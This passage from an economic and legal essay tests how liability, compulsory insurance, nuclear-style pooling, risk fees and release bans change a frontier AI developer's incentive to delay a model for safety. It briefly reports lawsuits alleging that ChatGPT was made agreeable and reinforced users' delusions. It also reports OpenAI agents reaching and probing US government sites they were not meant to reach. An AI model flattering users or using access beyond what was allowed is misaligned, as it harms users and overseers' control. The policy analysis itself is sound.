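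| Δw rises to 5.8 percentage points, as in a very close race | No change | $321 trillion |
| G falls to $0.4 trillion | No change | $8.9 trillion |
| G rises to $30 trillion | No change | $664 trillion |

The developer could pay every award in the middle column and none in the last.

Whether the developer runs the test depends on the legal inputs. With a $100 billion award, the developer stops running it if its chance of having to pay falls below about 13%, if it expects to wait more than 13 years or if it discounts at more than 25% a year. All of these are possible. *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In this calculation, harms that are hard to trace lower q, and delay raises T.

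The legal inputs matter much less for the six-week delay. Making payment certain and immediate would shrink the break-even award by a factor of 11, to $5 trillion, which the developer still couldn't pay. The cost of waiting and the resulting reduction in risk each have a much wider range. Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of about 50, and nobody knows whether six more weeks of safety work would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point or by five points.

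Liability could cause the delay only if several inputs were favourable at once. Suppose finishing a close second is worth nearly as much as winning, so that waiting costs $3 billion. If the six-week delay also cut the risk by five percentage points and judgment came within two years, the break-even award would be $270 billion. The developer could pay that, although it is nearly three times the award it expects.

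All these figures assume that the developer does not pass the damages it pays on to others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models an AI provider and the businesses that build on its system, finds that this may not hold. Liability gives the provider a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers profits for both the provider and those businesses, which reduces what they can all invest. In one case the provider charges higher access fees and safety investment does not change. The invented developer could raise its prices more easily if its rivals faced the same liability, since customers would have no cheaper alternative.

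### If rivals have to wait too

The delay is so expensive mainly because competitors keep going while the developer waits. Friedman describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which every company might prefer a slower race, but any company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

In Gan's model, a developer's chance of winning the prize depends on when it arrives relative to its rivals, and each month of lead improves its odds against any one of them by about 8%. For the invented developer, a six-week delay would lower its chance from 20% to about 18.4%, which is slightly worse than the one-point loss assumed here and would cost $40 billion. If every rival also waited six weeks, its chance would stay at 20%, so both Δw and the $25 billion figure would fall to zero.

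The developer would still earn its future profits, but later. At the 3% yearly discount rate Gan uses, delaying $1 trillion of value by six weeks costs about $3.5 billion. That is probably an overestimate, because existing products would continue to sell. If an accident would halve the company's value, reducing its risk by half a percentage point is worth $2.5 billion, so the delay would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.7 points. But at a 15% discount rate, the delay would cost $17 billion, and the developer would still object to it.

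Gan finds a similar drop. The threshold for accepting one more month of delay falls from 8.3% to 0.25% under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint value. The period of fastest progress in Gan's scenario then lasts 69 months instead of 18.

These numbers still rest on Gan's assumed research share, and competition for the prize is not the only cause. The labs' disregard for the danger they add for one another multiplies its effect. Competition explains about 91% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan removes the labs' disregard first.

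A single lab can't get the same result by setting an example, because in the model its rivals slow down only part of the way. A rule that bound only American developers would have a similar weakness. If companies abroad would gain a quarter of the percentage point that the hypothetical developer loses by waiting, a six-week delay for every US lab would still cost that developer more than $6 billion, before counting the profits it would earn later.

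## Testing proposals that would raise the payment or bring it forward

The six-week delay costs the hypothetical developer $25 billion and removes about $45 million of expected liability. Legal scholars and economists have proposed several ways to raise the second figure. Each proposal changes a different term of the inequality, so one can test it by repeating the calculation with only that term changed.

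### Compulsory insurance

A law that made frontier developers buy insurance would turn a possible judgment in eight years into a bill every year. Roughly,

yearly premium = h × q × L × loading

where h is the chance of an accident, q the chance that the developer has to pay for it and L the most the policy pays out. The loading is the insurer's mark-up for expenses, profit and doubts about the odds.

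An insurer earns interest on the premium until it pays the claim. At 5% a year for eight years, it needs only 67 cents now for each dollar of claims, and a loading of 1.5 brings that back to about a dollar. On these assumptions, a $20 billion policy for a developer with a 2% accident risk costs

0.02 × 0.3 × $20 billion = $120 million

a year. If the six-week delay cuts the risk to 1.5%, the premium falls to $90 million. As a distant liability, the same $20 billion gave the developer only $9 million of reason to wait. It still bears the other $80 billion of the award itself, which counts for $36 million, so the delay now saves $66 million instead of $45 million.

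The $20 billion is Trout's upper bound on what commercial insurers could cover for one company, and it looks optimistic for AI. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and he expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million.

Those prices are at least ten times the 0.6% in the example. If $20 billion of cover were available at such rates, and the premium fell in proportion to the risk, the delay would save $300 million to $500 million. But insurers charge that much because they can't tell how likely a catastrophe is, so they probably wouldn't cut the price by a quarter in return for six more weeks of testing.

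If the delay doesn't change the premium, insurance weakens the developer's incentive to wait. The developer no longer bears the first $20 billion of damages, so waiting saves it only $36 million. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once someone else carries the risk.

### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurers can limit moral hazard by inspecting customers, refusing to cover the worst ones and paying for safety research. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the harm insurance does to incentives. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, though he says it did not fund the research.

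He argues that insurance helps most with rare disasters that harm third parties. Studies he cites find that insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, tends to make firms more careful, though insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes makes them less careful. Insurers also give far more attention to policies above about $100 million. They do better when they specialise in one industry, and better still when their customers own them. A monopoly helps too, because no competitor can copy the insurer's safety research and undercut its prices.

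Nuclear insurance meets most of these conditions. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that writes liability coverage for US reactors, employs engineers and adds surcharges for plants that do poorly in inspections. In 1981 researchers calculated from its premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, compared with once in 20,000 in the government's best-known study. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

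Terrorism is the counterexample. Before September 2001, US insurers typically included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and they then lost $32.5 billion in the September 11 attacks. Chicago's O'Hare Airport afterwards paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have thought of it, even with little data. That is mildly encouraging for AI-assisted cyberattacks, which insurers have already considered, but less so for dangers they have not thought of.

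He therefore recommends a narrow mandate. Only the few frontier companies would have to buy insurance, with limits of at least $2 billion, against named catastrophes that policies normally exclude. They could not use a captive, the kind of in-house insurer that OpenAI has discussed. Since no ordinary insurer would sell such a policy, the government would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer they jointly own, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if they did not. In the example, a $2 billion policy adds about $2 million to the $45 million. That premium is far too small to matter, so any benefit would have to come from the mutual's inspections and research.

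### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

Insurance on its own leaves q at 0.3. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) combines insurance with a change in who is liable and for what. The scheme covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the kind of target.

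Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and the developer would lose most of its usual defences. It would also be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer, not the cloud company that ran the model or the business that used it. Insurers would then not have to cover the same accident several times and could put all their capacity behind one policy. The drawback is that a hospital using a model carelessly would no longer fear a lawsuit over it.

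The third element is a cap. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so they would be better off with a cap set well above what developers could otherwise pay and backed by compulsory insurance. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make anyone more careful, and thinks it would mainly shrink the industry. He also expects insurance premiums to restrain overconfident developers, because the premiums would be based on an outsider's estimate of the danger instead of their own.

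If strict liability doubles q to 0.6 and insurance covers $20 billion, the delay saves $60 million in premiums and $72 million in uninsured liability. The total of $132 million is nearly three times the original figure, and about half a percent of what the delay costs.

By December 2025, Trout had partly changed his mind. He had treated developers' inability to pay as the main problem, but was surprised to find little sign of it among the biggest developers. He still thought a sudden $20 billion bill might bankrupt Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion by his figures, but Anthropic's fundraising since then strengthens his revised view. He now puts more weight on the race itself, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can copy.

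### How the United States insures nuclear plants

Trout's proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because utilities would not build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a 5% surcharge, the two layers provide roughly $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether anyone else pays.

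In return, after a severe release of radiation, the reactor's owner must waive most legal defences and take on all the liability, including any that would otherwise fall on suppliers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site's first layer of insurance at about $1.5 million, or 0.3% of the $500 million limit. That is far below the 6% to 10% that insurers mentioned to Trout for AI. However, American Nuclear Insurers sells the $500 million as a single limit for the whole life of the site.

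No accident has yet required payments from the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children living nearby to leave. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who evacuated, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, but the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

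The scheme could pay slowly and fall short after a larger disaster. No reactor has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year to the shared pool, so collecting all of it would take nearly seven years. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

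The full pool for one nuclear incident would cover about a sixth of the $100 billion award against the hypothetical developer. The developer alone could pay 30 times the amount in the pool, even after an accident halved the company's value.

Copying the nuclear sums would weaken a developer's incentive to wait. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and each owes an equal fifth of the second layer whoever causes the accident. The developer that causes it pays about $3.2 billion, plus premiums on its $500 million policy. Even if payment were certain and immediate, reducing the risk by half a percentage point would save that developer only about $18 million. The cap accounts for part of the fall in this saving, but most of it comes from rivals paying four-fifths of the second layer.

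### Is the cap a subsidy?

The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), thought it obvious that the nuclear industry saves money every quarter in which it does not have to insure its full risk. Defenders of the liability cap had replied that taxpayers had paid nothing because no accident had ever exceeded the limit. Heyes compared this to the government paying for his car insurance, which would help him whether or not he crashed.

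Nobody knows how large the subsidy is. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) extrapolated from the premiums for the first $160 million of cover. They estimated the subsidy at $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Heyes and a co-author found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts, and cut the estimate by a factor of about ten.

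Heyes then said he did not trust his own correction, because the method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds of a meltdown and has priced them correctly, and he was sure that no one did. He thought the subsidy could be anything from half a cent to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* later used engineering studies instead of premiums and estimated that the subsidy was probably worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

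For AI, whether the cap is a subsidy depends on what a developer would otherwise pay. A developer that had to pay $16.3 billion at once, alone and without a defence, would be worse off under the cap than under ordinary tort law, where the $100 billion award counts for only about $9 billion. The cap is clearly a subsidy if rivals share the bill, or if it is compared with paying for all the harm.

The original reason for capping nuclear liability also doesn't apply to frontier AI. The Congressional Research Service calls the limits crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power. Frontier AI has grown without a liability cap, and Anthropic's share offering alone raised nearly six times as much as the entire nuclear pool.

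### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, also proposes sharing the bill. A developer that causes a catastrophe would pay until it had nothing left, and then all the other frontier developers would cover the rest. He takes the idea from the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

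Having five developers pay together raises W for the victims. In a $2 trillion disaster that left each developer with $300 billion, the one responsible could pay 15% of the damages, while all five could pay 75%. In a $16 trillion disaster that left each with $100 billion, all five could pay about 3%.

The scheme would not change the six-week delay example, though, because the hypothetical developer can already pay the $100 billion award and its rivals would owe nothing. It also would not make the developer itself pay more after a larger disaster, because the developer cannot pay more than it has.

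The new incentive applies to the rivals. If the delay also made the $2 trillion disaster half a percentage point less likely, it would cut the other four companies' expected liability by about $540 million. They would have a reason to inspect the developer, complain to regulators about it or help it become safer. Friedman points out that tools for detecting and restraining dangerous AI behaviour are easy to copy, so a company earns little by inventing them. Companies that might have to pay for one another's disasters would gain by giving such tools away.

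The nuclear industry offers some evidence that companies will police each other. Utilities that belong to the industry's mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But utilities seldom compete for the same customers, whereas an AI developer in a similar arrangement would have to open its models and methods to competitors.

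Careful developers might also pay for careless ones. Friedman would set each company's share by its riskiness, using a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Those are easy to measure, but they mostly reflect how big a company is. Two developers with the same computing power and revenue would owe the same, even if one tested its models for six weeks longer. A catastrophe that bankrupted one company could also bankrupt the most careful one.

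Friedman worries about bankrupting a developer that might be on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or whose staff and technology could pass to someone less scrupulous. He suggests that rivals could start paying earlier, perhaps through loans that the responsible company must repay. That would bring back the moral hazard that his rule that the responsible company pays first is meant to prevent. He answers that the public already bears this hazard when a developer can't pay, and that rivals are better able to reduce it.

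Friedman wants companies to agree on safety practices and audits, and would write an antitrust exemption into the statute to protect them. Companies could easily use the same meetings to collude on prices or keep out a new competitor. But the scheme could matter most if it let developers agree to slow down. On the earlier estimates, a six-week delay would cost the hypothetical developer between $3.5 billion and $17 billion if every developer waited together, instead of $25 billion if it waited alone. A regulator could approve agreements about testing and release dates while leaving the ordinary law on prices in place.

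### Charging for risk before any harm

Punitive damages after near misses would make developers pay before a catastrophe, but only if a smaller accident came first. A government could instead charge developers for the risk itself. Trout suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort, selling cover for disasters too large for private insurers at premiums that reflect each developer's risk. For disasters that would leave nobody to insure, he accepts that the premium is really a tax, and would spend the money on safety.

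A fee of this kind removes q and the discount for delay, since no victim has to win a case and no court has to reach a judgment. Suppose the fee equals the chance of the accident times its harm. Cutting the risk of a $100 billion accident by half a percentage point then saves

0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

on top of the $45 million of liability. The delay still costs about 46 times as much as it saves.

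But a fee can also include harms that no company could pay for afterwards. If the six-week delay cut the risk of a $16 trillion pandemic by half a percentage point, the fee would fall by $80 billion and the developer would wait. The developer would still wait if the regulator put the reduction as low as 0.16 percentage points.

Like punitive damages for near misses, the fee depends on someone's estimate of the risk. At a 1% risk the fee is $160 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, so a small error in the estimate could close a safe company or let a dangerous one proceed. Trout mentions prediction markets as a possible way to set the price, but says they need considerable work first.

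A government could avoid the problem by charging a flat rate on something easy to measure, such as computing power. The federal fund for oil spills works this way, with a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout expects funds like this to produce the worst moral hazard, because a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. A flat rate on computing power would make large models more expensive without giving anyone a reason to test them for longer.

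### Money set aside in advance

Another proposal would make developers set money aside before they release a model. If they only have to hold the money, the rule protects victims if a developer goes bankrupt but changes nothing for a developer that can already pay. Trout asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, and his gut feeling is that they would not.

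A deposit that a court froze after an accident would have a larger effect. Suppose the developer hands over $100 billion and earns 5% interest on it. The developer gets the money back if a set period passes without an accident, but if one happens, the deposit stays frozen for the eight years that the lawsuits last.

Delay now hurts the developer instead of helping it, because it discounts at 15% and a dollar that comes back with interest after eight years is worth 45 cents to it. With a 70% chance of winning in court, it values each frozen dollar at about 31 cents. The accident therefore costs it about $69 billion even though it will probably win, and cutting the risk by half a percentage point is worth about $340 million.

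A freeze that cut the return on $100 billion from 15% to 5% would cost a developer about $10 billion a year, whether or not the developer was careful. It would also let people with weak claims extort settlements, unless a judge first had to find that they had a reasonable case.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour instead lowers liability for companies that submit to outside checks. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government license private bodies to certify frontier developers on a voluntary basis. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies could compete with different standards, under safeguards against a race to the bottom.

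Certification cuts q in the inequality to zero for misuse. It would not change q for the rogue swarm, since nobody misused anything. But if the $100 billion accident came from misuse, waiting another six weeks would save a certified developer nothing in liability, instead of $45 million.

Ball's bargain works only if the standard requires more care than the lost lawsuits would have induced. But developers can join and leave as they please, so the standard cannot demand more than the protection is worth to them. With a 2% accident risk, the developer's whole expected liability is about $180 million today. It would accept audits and tests that cost less than that, but would decline any standard that made it wait six weeks. Mandatory participation would remove this limit, but the scheme would then be ordinary regulation carried out by private inspectors.

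### Blocking the release

An order forbidding a release does not have to outbid the prize. It applies whether leading is worth $0.4 trillion or $30 trillion.

A developer could still defy the order, and a bigger prize gives it more reason to try. But a release is public, so punishment can be quick and nearly certain. Any certain penalty above $25 billion would be enough to make the developer wait, and it could pay that many times over. Damages for the accident would have to exceed $5 trillion to have the same effect, even with certain and immediate payment, because the developer multiplies them by the amount by which waiting reduces the risk, which is half a percentage point.

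The nuclear industry has always had such a power behind its liability rules, because nobody can run a reactor without a federal licence. Heyes observed that capping liability leaves the regulator to make sure that operators don't skimp on safety, and he doubted that regulators could do this. Ball and Friedman have the same doubt about AI. Friedman gives the example of a rule that requires audits only for models above a certain size, which would miss dangerous models if developers could build them below that size.

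These are good reasons to fear that a regulator would block the wrong model, but weaker reasons to prefer a risk fee, because setting a fee requires more knowledge than issuing an order. A regulator can issue an order once it decides that the danger is too high, but to set a fee it has to estimate how high the danger is and how much each precaution lowers it.

Compulsory insurance can also block a release if no insurer will cover the model. Trout regards halting AI development this way as a pyrrhic victory, so he wants a mutual or a pool ready to sell the cover. But by refusing to cover one dangerous model, an insurer could influence the six-week delay far more than it could through premiums.

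The table applies each proposal separately to the same delay, which costs $25 billion and makes the $100 billion accident half a percentage point less likely.

| Proposal | What it changes | Change to the $45 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion of compulsory insurance | Brings forward 2% of the award | Adds $2 million |
| $20 billion of compulsory insurance | Brings forward 20% of the award | Adds $21 million |
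| The same insurance with strict, exclusive liability | Also doubles q to 0.6 | Adds $87 million |
| A copy of the nuclear scheme with five developers | Makes payment certain and immediate, but caps and shares it | Subtracts $27 million |
| Shared residual liability | Raises W, but only for awards the developer can't pay | Adds nothing |
| A fee equal to the expected harm | Charges for the risk itself, without q or a wait | Adds $500 million |
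| A $100 billion deposit, frozen after an accident | Makes the wait costly for the developer | Adds about $300 million |
| A safe harbour that covers the accident | Cuts q to zero | Subtracts $45 million |
| An order blocking the release | Takes the choice away from the developer | Does not depend on it |

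## Checking the calculation against what developers have done

The calculation predicts that the threat of damages can make a developer run a $20 million safety test but not hold a model back for six weeks. Developers' conduct in 2025 and 2026 provides only a rough check on this, because a company that becomes more careful after a lawsuit may be reacting to bad press, to a regulator or to the injury itself.

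### The suits over ChatGPT

Most of the evidence on cheap precautions comes from OpenAI, which faces dozens of private suits, many over harm to ChatGPT users. The table lists the main suits and the changes OpenAI made.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break during long sessions |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue over his suicide, and OpenAI announces that parental controls are coming |
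| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches the parental controls |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits in California, four of them over suicides |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages and restricting those it thinks are under 18 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |
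| September 2026 | British Columbia sues |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight US states sue |
| 30 October 2026 | OpenAI announces new protections for teenagers |

The October suits may be the most serious so far. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed in state court, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the complaints also cover AI agents. OpenAI replied that many other AI products lack the age-specific protections it has built, and that it wants industry-wide policies.

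AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states are suing under consumer-protection laws. This makes q higher than in the families' cases, because a family has to prove that the chatbot caused a death, while a state can usually win by proving that the company misled people about its product. The payments can also be large. The same approach had already won $942 million from Meta, and Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

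### Did the suits cause the changes?

The parental controls are the best candidate. OpenAI announced them on the day the Raines sued and launched them five weeks later. It said the work was already under way, but the suit or its press coverage very probably determined the timing of the announcement. Other pressure followed almost at once. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and Adam's father testified to the Senate. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked OpenAI's corporate restructuring, wrote to the company about young users' safety.

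The case that lawsuits caused the other changes is weaker. The break reminders came three weeks before the Raines sued. OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT for Teens followed Florida's suit but came two months before the eight states filed, so the eight states' suits can't have caused it, although OpenAI may have expected them. The October protections, listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page, came 16 days after the states sued. A company can bring forward an announcement in that time, but it would struggle to design and test a new product.

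OpenAI has not published what any of this cost. If 50 engineers worked on the protections for six months, at $1 million a year each, the labour cost $25 million. The company may also have lost some business. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in October 2025 that its mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental-health problems, and that he planned to relax them for adults. OpenAI now takes in about $10 billion a quarter, so losing a tenth of a percent of its revenue would cost $40 million a year. On these assumptions, the protections cost $65 million in the first year.

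Liability could plausibly justify that much. If OpenAI would otherwise face 50 new death claims a year, each worth $10 million, with a 50% chance of having to pay each one, its expected bill would be $250 million a year. If the protections prevent half of those deaths, and OpenAI would have paid the claims two years later, they save about $93 million a year in today's money at a 15% discount rate.

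These claims deter better than claims over a rogue swarm would, even though each is far smaller, because the victims are easy to identify, OpenAI holds the logs of their conversations, and new claims keep arriving. The protections also did not slow the race, as OpenAI kept releasing new models while it fought the suits.

### The delays of 2026

Developers accepted delays in 2026, but for other stated reasons. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Those rules require OpenAI to slow development when a model could open new routes to severe harm. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré,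 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its Astra models for two weeks and put later training plans on hold.

The second pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The public learned of the pause hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

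No incident preceded Anthropic's delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He wanted time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", in words quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a higher standard of safety. The company is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

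Neither company gave liability as a reason. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because a developer that admitted pausing for fear of being sued would give future plaintiffs evidence that it knew its model was dangerous. The Hugging Face attack had also exposed OpenAI to a real claim, so liability may have played some part in the August pause. It is harder to see how liability could have decided Anthropic's, since no accident had happened and no lawsuit depended on the result.

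### Does this refute the $25 billion?

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's decision is that its delay cost far less than the $25 billion calculated for six weeks, since giving up that much would be extraordinarily generous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

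If the invented developer lost 2 to 3 days of progress instead of 42, and the cost fell in proportion, the delay would cost between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion. Cutting the accident risk by half a percentage point saves its shareholders $2.5 billion in expected lost business, so a delay like Anthropic's could pay for itself without any threat of damages. The $45 million of liability that the delay removed would cover less than 4% of its cost.

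Anthropic made a second commitment that could cost more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next. Lifland projects that continuing to do this while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. At the same rate, two lost weeks would cost the hypothetical developer more than $8 billion, but Anthropic could easily abandon the wait if it became expensive, because it is an experiment.

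OpenAI's September pause is harder to explain as a cheap gesture, because the company stopped training and evaluating its best models for 11 days. If a six-week pause costs $25 billion, 11 days costs about $6.5 billion. Fear of losing customers would justify that cost if the pause cut the risk of the accident by 1.3 percentage points, which is quite plausible for a company whose agents had just reached systems they were not supposed to reach. The same reduction in risk would remove only about $120 million of expected liability.

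On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. Anthropic's prospectus similarly warned investors that delaying, restricting or withholding a model for more testing could affect its competitive position and customer relationships, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* reports. Both companies have an interest in saying this, since OpenAI wants rules that bind its rivals and Anthropic wants protection from shareholders who might later complain. The warnings support a Δw above zero but don't help to measure it.

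A developer also has less to lose by pausing first if it expects its rivals to pause later. After Amodei's September essay, Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with a slowdown. The companies then stopped at different times and for different lengths, so this was not the joint wait that would bring Δw to zero.

Anthropic may also have been willing to accept a loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. Anthropic was also under pressure from people it wants to hire. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several well-known safety researchers had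 broken with it. Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. A company that recruits this way may make up some of the ground it loses through a delay by hiring better staff.

The $25 billion therefore remains the estimated cost of losing six full weeks to competitors, which no developer has yet done voluntarily. It is much too high for the kind of delay Anthropic chose.

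### Lobbying over liability

Some developers have worked to limit their liability, which they would have little reason to do if it counted for as little as the calculation suggests. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models liable for failing to take reasonable care against catastrophes. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

Lawmakers have since proposed both limiting and expanding developers' liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from many suits over professionals' use of their models, provided the developers published technical details. Later that year Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers for product liability under federal law. California passed a law that stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that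 an AI system acted on its own.

The clearest case came in April 2026, when OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would shield frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, which OpenAI presented as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available.

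The invented developer would gain a good deal from such a law. With a 2% accident risk, its total expected liability is about $180 million. If juries found the developer reckless in a quarter of the cases it lost, and every state adopted the Illinois rule, that liability would fall by about $135 million. A lobbying campaign with a 5% chance of achieving this is worth almost $7 million. OpenAI spent about $3 million on all its federal lobbying in 2025. Lobbying is itself a cheap precaution, so a developer would pay for it whether its expected liability was $180 million or $18 billion. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill therefore shows only that liability is worth a few million dollars of effort.

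Ordinary lawsuits give a developer another reason to want limits on liability, even if it isn't worried about catastrophes. Defending fifty suits at $5 million each would cost $250 million, more than the invented developer's expected liability for the accident, and it pays its lawyers even when it wins. Lawsuits also expose internal emails. But a bill that covers only very large harms, like the one in Illinois, would do little to reduce these legal fees or keep emails private. OpenAI's support for that bill is better evidence that it takes catastrophic claims seriously, or that it wants a single rule in place before states write harsher ones.

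By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's position costs it little. Amodei's November essay says that AI regulation should not weaken existing tort liability, and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. But the liability he defends depends on fault, with each party paying its own share. That is roughly today's law, under which the invented developer reduces its expected liability by only $45 million if it waits six weeks.

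Opponents of a slowdown can favour liability too. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, responded to Amodei's September essay by telling the industry to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, which quotes him, is largely unsympathetic to Sacks but agrees that liability is a key issue, because technology companies have long left other people to bear the costs they create. If lawsuits were likely to force long delays, someone who wants AI to advance quickly would have less reason to recommend liability.

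### The Ford Pinto memo

No frontier developer has published a comparison of expected damages with the value of a faster release. The usual example of a company making one is Ford. In 1973 two of its engineers compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks in crashes with the benefit:

| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
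| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

In the popular account, Ford knew that its small car, the Pinto, could catch fire when hit from behind, and decided that paying the victims was cheaper than spending $11 a car to prevent the fires. The change would have cost almost three times its $49.5 million in benefits.

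The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo for the federal car-safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule. The figures concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered all cars and light trucks sold in the United States in a year, not just Pintos. The $200,000 was the regulator's own estimate of what a death cost society, not Ford's forecast of what juries would award.

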